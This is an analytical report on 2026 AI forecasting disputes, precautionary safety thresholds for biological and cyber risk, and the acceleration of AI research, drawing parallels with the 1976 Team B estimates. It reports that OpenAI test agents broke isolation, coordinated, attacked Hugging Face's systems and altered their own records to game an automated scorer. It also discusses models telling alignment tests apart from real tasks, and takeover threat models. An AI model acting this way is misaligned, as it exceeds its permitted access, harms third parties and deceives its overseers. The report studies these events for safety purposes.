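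They openly admitted their failure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. Such an unlikely result is strong evidence against the model if the measurement is right, and a good reason to check the measurement carefully. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.2 (1.3 to the power of 0.8). Anthropic had also withheld the most important evidence, and OpenAI reported a much smaller acceleration on a similar measure.

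The group also extended several trends other than METR's, and these gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But one used Anthropic's ratings of its own automation and another used people's reports of how much AI helped them, so the forecasts could share a bias that averaging would not remove.

Other people also changed their views. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called his view an outlier. By 19 November the alarm had reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

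In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of these changes but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He wondered why anyone had needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying about themselves for months. This is a fair criticism of the forecasters' method, because anyone who expected METR to find roughly what Anthropic had claimed should have changed their dates before the report and moved less in November.

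The sceptics have conceded less, though they have said when their view might no longer hold. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They had also written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He wanted people to take that possibility seriously, but denied that anything a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still arguing for the framework on 9 October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), four weeks before METR's report.

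Two other sceptics answered the November forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts assume. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, pointed out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a claim about direction with claims about speed and scale. He accepts the claim about direction. The two teams had in effect agreed on direction in their joint statement, and since then they have mostly disputed speed.

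### How this differed from 1976

Unlike Team B, which had agreed to argue an assigned position, Kokotajlo and Narayanan were not told what to argue. But each had a reputation tied to one answer, which can have a similar effect. The best evidence that the AI Futures group was not simply arguing its side is that in 2025 it revised its forecasts to later dates, even though this weakened its case. Pipes's panel wrote only one report, so it had no opportunity to make a similar revision.

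The AI forecasters also argued openly, whereas the public first learned of Team B's work through leaks. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures writers replied to one another over months, quoting each other at length, and any reader could check whether the quotations were fair. Readers could check less in November 2026, because the evidence that changed the forecasts most was a company secret that only METR's researchers and Anthropic could examine.

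Some of the claims can also be scored, unlike most of Team B's. Anyone can compare the tournament's percentages with what happened, but the November forecasts will be harder to check. No company will ever have to choose between its AI systems and the world's best researchers working without AI, so somebody will have to judge which it would have preferred. Lifland and his colleagues also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much, while urging the industry to pause. If the companies do pause, the forecast will go untested, like the Rumsfeld Commission's estimates for countries that may never have decided to build a missile. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will outdo the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, which nobody can confirm before 2075.

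Both teams saw the difficulty, and in their joint statement they said they were working together on measures that would show in advance which of the two futures was coming. They have until the end of 2027 to agree on a measure that would settle whether a superhuman AI researcher exists.

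## AI safety measures triggered by what cannot be ruled out

While the forecasters argued about 2027, AI companies had to decide how to protect models they had already built. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy that lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to stricter safeguards once a model reaches it. Both companies have also applied the safeguards to models that had not clearly reached a threshold, because they could not rule out that the models had reached it.

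Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to apply the stricter standard if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Its testers try to clear most models with "rule-out" tests, on which a poor score shows that the model lacks the ability. To show that a model has reached a threshold, they need "rule-in" tests, which are much harder to run because they usually involve measuring how much better people do with the model than without it. A model that does well on the rule-out tests can therefore be too capable to clear, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

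The companies assume that somebody wants a weapon, as the Rumsfeld Commission did in its "could" estimates, and ask only whether the model would help that person get it. But "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "could". The commissioners said that North Korea had the ability, while Anthropic said only that its tests had not shown that the model lacked it. A company with bad tests could rule out nothing, so the finding depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model.

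### Two decisions about biology

Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The threshold in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most worried about biological weapons. It asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring one, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model whose safeguards it had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, 2.53 times as high.

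Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic thought it was too close to be cleared. That was reasonable, because if the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same plans would have put Opus 4 over the limit. The trial could have shown that the risk was acceptable, but it could hardly have shown significant additional risk, because even perfect plans would have been only four times as good as the internet group's. Anthropic also accepted a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold improvement, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, nobody could have reached it either.

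The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic tested at the same time and released without the stricter safeguards. The figures come from Anthropic's published account of its tests.

| Test | Score needed to clear a model | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | 2.8 times or less | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | 55% | 83% |
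| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions answered better than experts | Fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Both models fell on the same side of all four published limits, so those limits do not explain why Anthropic cleared one and not the other. Opus 4 did pass the 80 per cent mark at which the first virology task counts as evidence of a dangerous ability, and Deloitte's experts found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. Anthropic also keeps some results secret. But after its previous model, it had decided to launch the next most advanced one under the stricter safeguards even if it had not established that they were necessary, so the tests of Opus 4 mattered less to that decision than they seemed to.

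OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High. It reasoned that each recent model had been only slightly better than the one before, but that many small improvements could add up to crossing the threshold. Team B had made the same argument against estimators who judged each Soviet weapon separately.

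The evidence was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, but it did no better than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting. Seven outside experts thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI added that test scores are a lower bound on ability, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more. Low scores therefore cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, which is presumably why Anthropic wants a margin below the threshold.

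### The trial of 153 novices

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having run a trial of how much its models help people, and that trial had measured written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported results from novices working in a real laboratory.

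The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and were taught only safety and how to use AI. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

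Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to show much either way, because almost everybody failed. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. The trial would miss a doubling 64 per cent of the time, and would find no effect about 95 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. After seeing the result, they should put the probability of a doubling at 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 per cent. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22 per cent. The result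 is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help moderately, and stronger evidence that it doesn't help a great deal.

This calculation uses only the main result, and the other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is slightly below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, although that limit applied to written plans for a whole weapon, not to single laboratory tasks.

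The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the work may have been easier than a real attacker's. But the participants could not study at home, 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI's experts were worried about one unusually persistent person, and an average over students is a poor guide to how such a person would do. However, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

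### Two decisions about cyberattacks

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was already treating its GPT-5 models as High in biology. The High threshold for cyber covers models that remove the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all past attacks that did severe harm required finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently. OpenAI tested for each of these skills and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it was the first model to pass all three tests, though OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient". The simulated networks, for instance, had no defenders who might notice an intruder.

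OpenAI had not given the rating to the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, the older model scored 87 per cent and the newer one 90, a difference of about one of the test's 34 challenges. If this test decided the rating, a very small improvement changed which safeguards applied, as will happen with any fixed threshold.

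The next case moved much faster. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the level above High, in its unreleased model Astra. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed it did. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding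 each step.

The possibility became a finding in 25 days. The finding came from the company that built Astra and concerned only the model's abilities. The company did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for an attack.

### Possibility, probability and cost

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a possibility with no probability attached can justify anything. They doubt that anyone has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and prefer measures that would make society more resilient whatever happens. Unquantified possibilities can justify either releasing a model or withholding it, since nobody can rule out that it will help a terrorist, or that withholding it will delay a vaccine or leave a hospital's computers unrepaired. The biology trial gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because experts and superforecasters misjudged both the effect of AI and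 the difficulty of the work. They had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to succeed.

The companies reply that the burden of caution is small compared with the harm it might prevent. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that when the company was unsure whether it could rule out its model helping a novice terrorist, it wanted to "bias towards caution". An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without safeguards, although nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommended OpenAI's decision in *Risky Business* as an example to other developers.

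The strength of this reply depends on how much the measure costs. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 units and each of the measures below would halve its probability. A measure is then worth taking if the probability of the disaster without it is above the measure's cost divided by 5,000. All the costs are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a narrow set of questions | 1 | 0.02% |
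| Pause some work for a few weeks | 50 | 1% |
| Withhold the model for a year | 1,000 | 20% |

"We cannot rule it out" is equally true in all three rows. It is a convincing argument for the filter, since hardly anyone who has looked at the evidence would confidently put the probability below 0.02 per cent. Withholding a model requires an argument that the probability is above 20 per cent, and being unable to rule something out does not show that.

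The measures Anthropic took in 2025 were near the top of the table. Its filters block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They need a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes stop legitimate questions, though Anthropic can exempt researchers it has vetted. Restrictions in cybersecurity have greater drawbacks, because defenders need the same skills as attackers, and OpenAI has said that it wants defenders to have them as easily as possible. The pause in work on Astra was also more disruptive than a filter, but by then OpenAI had stronger evidence than either company had in 2025.

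### Checking the triggers

The missile forecasts of 1998 depended on a foreign government's secret decision, but an AI company can test its own model again a week later. Outsiders can test it too if the company agrees to switch off the safeguards, and Hong's team tested one of the models whose rating was in doubt this way. The companies publish at least some of their thresholds, so readers can compare a model's scores with them, as in the table for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's rule lets it remove the safeguards if it later concludes that a model is below the threshold, which is easier than cancelling a missile defence.

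Only the Astra case has led to a public finding that the model had the ability in question. Anthropic has not announced whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as having an ability called CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The thresholds had changed by then, much as the missile estimators' measures changed between 1995 and 1999, so a later result may not answer the question Anthropic asked in 2025.

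A fair assessment of the rule would count both the models that companies restricted unnecessarily and the dangerous ones they cleared. Retesting Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex with better methods would help with the second count. Waiting to see whether anyone builds a weapon would not, because the absence of one could mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried, or that the models were of little use. Only a trial with the safeguards off can separate these explanations, and the one Hong and colleagues ran used models from mid-2025.

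## Rival readings of the same AI evidence

OpenAI took 25 days to establish what Astra was able to do. It is harder to say why several hundred of its other agents had broken into another company's computers in July 2026, and informed people have drawn very different lessons from the same records. They also disagree over how much AI has sped up AI research. This report, not these writers, draws the parallels with 1976 below. One critic of OpenAI drew a comparison with air-crash investigators instead.

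### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI gave a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of agents, AI models that work through long tasks on their own. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product.

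In July, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* gave the obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) set that explanation aside. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

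The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But the agents thought an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, which could not work for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. They therefore hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records kept at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first evening and passed.

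Later that year Paul Christiano drew a much bleaker lesson in the Hinton Lectures. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published them, summarised him as saying that the incident followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. In the lectures, Christiano spoke of "an escalating conflict" with the systems people build. He thought there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, after which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them.

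The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wijk and colleagues explain why the agents attacked, while Christiano describes how the attack unfolded. The agents found one another, divided up the work, tampered with some of their own records and got into someone else's machines. Just as Pipes's chef and gang leader need the same knife, agents with a far worse goal would have needed to take the same steps.

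However, the two missing steps are what distinguish a takeover attempt from very elaborate cheating. The SS-20 missile is a similar case because Soviet engineers could have added the missing third stage but never did. A defender of Christiano could answer that the Soviet government would have had to decide to convert the missile, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided to have the agents attack anyone. The agents went from a faulty test to another company's servers in about three days.

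The investigators could not say how close the agents were to the missing steps. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. But OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. The newsletter *AI #185* later reported an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and said the incident changed the interpretation of the timeline. Christiano's word "escalating" is a claim about a sequence of events, and the investigators saw mainly one week of that sequence.

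OpenAI also asked whether the nature of the test had contributed. The investigators said it had, because an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. This suggests a third, milder reading, in which the remedy is to write better tests. This is reasonable, but many of the tasks people give to AI outside a laboratory will also turn out to be impossible.

Cotra accepted the finding about the scorer and was alarmed anyway. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. She and Christiano also come from the same circle, since METR began as the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads. Anyone looking for the widest range of opinion about the incident would have to ask people outside that circle, and the Senate committee made a similar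 point about Team B.

### Human motives and written thoughts

Mirror-imaging is harder to avoid with AI agents than it was with Soviet marshals, because the agents write like people. When one agent discovered the messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for the second agent's name so that people could honour virtuous agents. What the agents wrote does not show that the first was excited or the second virtuous in the way a person would be.

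Pipes's alternative to mirror-imaging was to start from what you know about the other party. Most of what anyone knows about an AI agent concerns its training. Developers reward models for high scores, which would explain why the agents focused so heavily on the scorer. One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why so many joined in. The investigators had no mandate to check. Christiano also argues from training, so it would be unfair to accuse him of assuming that machines want power because people do. The weakest step in his argument is from wanting a high score to wanting control over the people who award it.

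Expecting an agent to share its makers' view of a test's purpose is also mirror-imaging. A student who found a question impossible would probably tell the examiner, and might reasonably expect some credit for noticing, whereas these agents treated the test as a matter of producing whatever the scorer would accept.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied to the investigators included the agents' private reasoning, a kind of evidence the Cold War estimators lacked. This is still soft data, and its value depends on whom the writer expected to read it. The agents seem to have thought the scorer would look at their actions and not their reasoning, where they discussed cheating quite openly. Whenever the investigators saw an agent give a reason for altering its records, the reason was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

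Someone could read the transcripts as Team B read Soviet statements, believing only the alarming ones. That reader could dismiss all the talk about the scorer as a cover story, and then nothing in the transcripts could count in favour of METR's explanation. But later models may not be as open as these agents, because they might learn that people read their reasoning.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model, so it was partly as if the CIA in 1976 had relied on Soviet officers to summarise Soviet documents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The investigators caught several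 of its errors late, expected others to remain, and could not rule out that it had lied.

The Hugging Face agents misbehaved during a test of ability, not one designed to check their honesty. If models can recognise honesty tests, this misconduct is more informative than good conduct in such a test would be. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) with 36 tests of ability, according to a summary in METR's *Notes* from 16 November. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

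A model that recognises an alignment test, like a Soviet spokesman talking to Western reporters, knows it is being watched. Its good behaviour is evidence of good motives only to the extent that a badly motivated model would have behaved differently. The same rule applied to the missing anti-submarine system. Bad behaviour can also have an innocent explanation, since an agent might treat everything inside a test as part of a game. But Hugging Face was a real company, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking it was outside their task and unethical.

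### How much faster AI research has become

The second dispute is about numbers. The doubling in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was an index combining the models' scores on many tests. The result varied with the choice of models and method.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
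|---|---|
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, in its own earlier document | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the low figure in the first row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would make the acceleration partly an illusion, because scores that started too low would exaggerate the later rise.

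According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Unreleased models account for some of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi conceded that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but he thought the internal models ruled this out. The research group Epoch AI had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It tested which of several curves best predicted data that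 had not been used to fit them. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies introduced these models in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of their effect, and Epoch's finding neither confirms nor contradicts METR's.

Ramez Naam argued from companies' records that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasters assume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives newer figures for how often its agents complete research tasks on their own.

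| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's point about the level still holds, since the agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. But the forecasters can point to the agents' improvement. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for success rates, the estimated length of task at which the agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months or so, not far from the four months that METR found on its tests. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four numbers, and the researchers may have been giving the agents different kinds of work by October. The average also combines very different success rates, such as 79 per cent for monitoring training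 runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

AI can fail at long tasks and still double the speed of research. If it did half the work on every project instantly, and people did the other half at their old speed, each project would take half as long. Anthropic's employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By the same arithmetic, a project would finish 12 times as fast only if people were left with a twelfth of the work. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because the staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and because individual productivity gains differ from company-wide gains.

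Part of the argument over productivity concerns what the word means. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tried to clarify the claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that the company would do just as well without AI if its employees did four hours' work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. Redwood's writer thought this very unlikely.

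Figures for code output have caused similar confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as much code per engineer per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, on standard economic assumptions, a rise of that size still meant coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. The two claims are compatible, since a threefold gain would satisfy both.

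Anthropic's published estimate was lower than METR's. Its public report in August described a large gain in speed that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just under two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version could learn that Anthropic's estimate was below two, but not how close to two it was.

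### Who held the evidence

In both cases the companies, not a government, let in the outside experts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that President Trump's administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The table compares the terms with those of 1976.

| | Objectives panel, 1976 | Hugging Face inquiry | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
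| Who admitted the outsiders | The CIA, under pressure from PFIAB | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| People and time | Ten people, mostly part-time, for 12 weeks | Three people for six days | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks |
| What they saw | All the government's information on the subject | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Internal data, plus about 15 interviews |
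| Who controlled publication | The CIA, which kept the report secret | OpenAI could remove anything not already public | Anthropic could do the same |
| Who gave the other side | The A Team, at formal meetings | OpenAI, in its own report | Anthropic, in its risk reports |

The outsiders had good access in some ways. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice after they complained of gaps in the data, and they eventually got most of the relevant transcripts. But they could publish only 30 fragments of the agents' reasoning word for word and had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, and METR had neither seen it nor agreed to check it. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) listed matters that the company had still not disclosed.

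METR itself had wanted a fuller investigation. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the proposal, it would also establish whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work, and might take weeks or months. The critic on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give outsiders the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and thought the law should require this if companies would not offer it. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent.

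They also admitted a conflict of interest: they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions. METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face case. Access probably matters more to METR than the money does. An evaluator that depends on invitations is in a weaker position than Team B, whose members could insult the CIA's estimators without losing anything.

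Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had withheld so much from METR's readers because publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that withholding this made METR's work harder to check. His reason is a serious one, but the public had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell who was right.

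Anthropic has reasons to want both a high and a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may pay more for a company that improves its product twice as fast. A high figure also strengthens the case of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September urged the industry to slow down. But a high figure could also put the company over the early-warning threshold for automated research in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". A reader therefore can't tell from the company's incentives which way to adjust its figures.

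METR's estimate has one advantage over Team B's conclusions. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who report a larger effect than they expected are more credible than people chosen for the conclusion they would reach. METR has also criticised Anthropic when it could have kept quiet, finding in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

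Still, METR assessed both cases, and neither company is known to have given the same private data to a second outside team. A reviewer who thought Naam was right might have asked Anthropic's researchers different questions. McCandlish says the evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed in the company are separate from this work. If Anthropic chose some of them because they doubted rapid progress, their agreement with METR would support its findings more than another METR report would.

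### Experiments and deadlines

An AI developer can copy a model, change one circumstance and watch what the copies do, which intelligence analysts could not do with the Soviet build-up. To separate METR's explanation from Christiano's fears, a researcher could give one group of agents only tasks that are possible, tell a second group that nobody will check its method, and put a simulated supervisor between a third group and its goal. If the agents' only motive was to satisfy the scorer, the first two groups should have little reason to attack anything. The third would show whether agents treat a person as an obstacle. Researchers would have to run the experiment in a sealed simulation of the outside world, and the results would show less as models got better at recognizing simulations.

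Investigators of the July attack could not question the research model, which would have been the most useful subject, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it means they have to study the model through its old transcripts, much as historians of the Cold War work from archives. They can still experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made up only a small part of the group.

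Events have also settled some questions much faster than they did after 1976. The theory that the agents wanted the answer key lasted about six weeks. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its speed within weeks of METR's. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the finding. The index will show by the autumn of 2027 whether the pace held.

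Christiano's forecast will be harder to score. He said that no model or comparable past event could supply a number, and that any figure was subjective opinion. He put the risk at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and carelessly as they could, and lower but still very high under realistic policies. He also saw a "meaningful" risk within six to 12 months, without saying how large. If nothing happens in that time, that won't show he was wrong, because a risk of 5 per cent, for example, would usually pass without incident.
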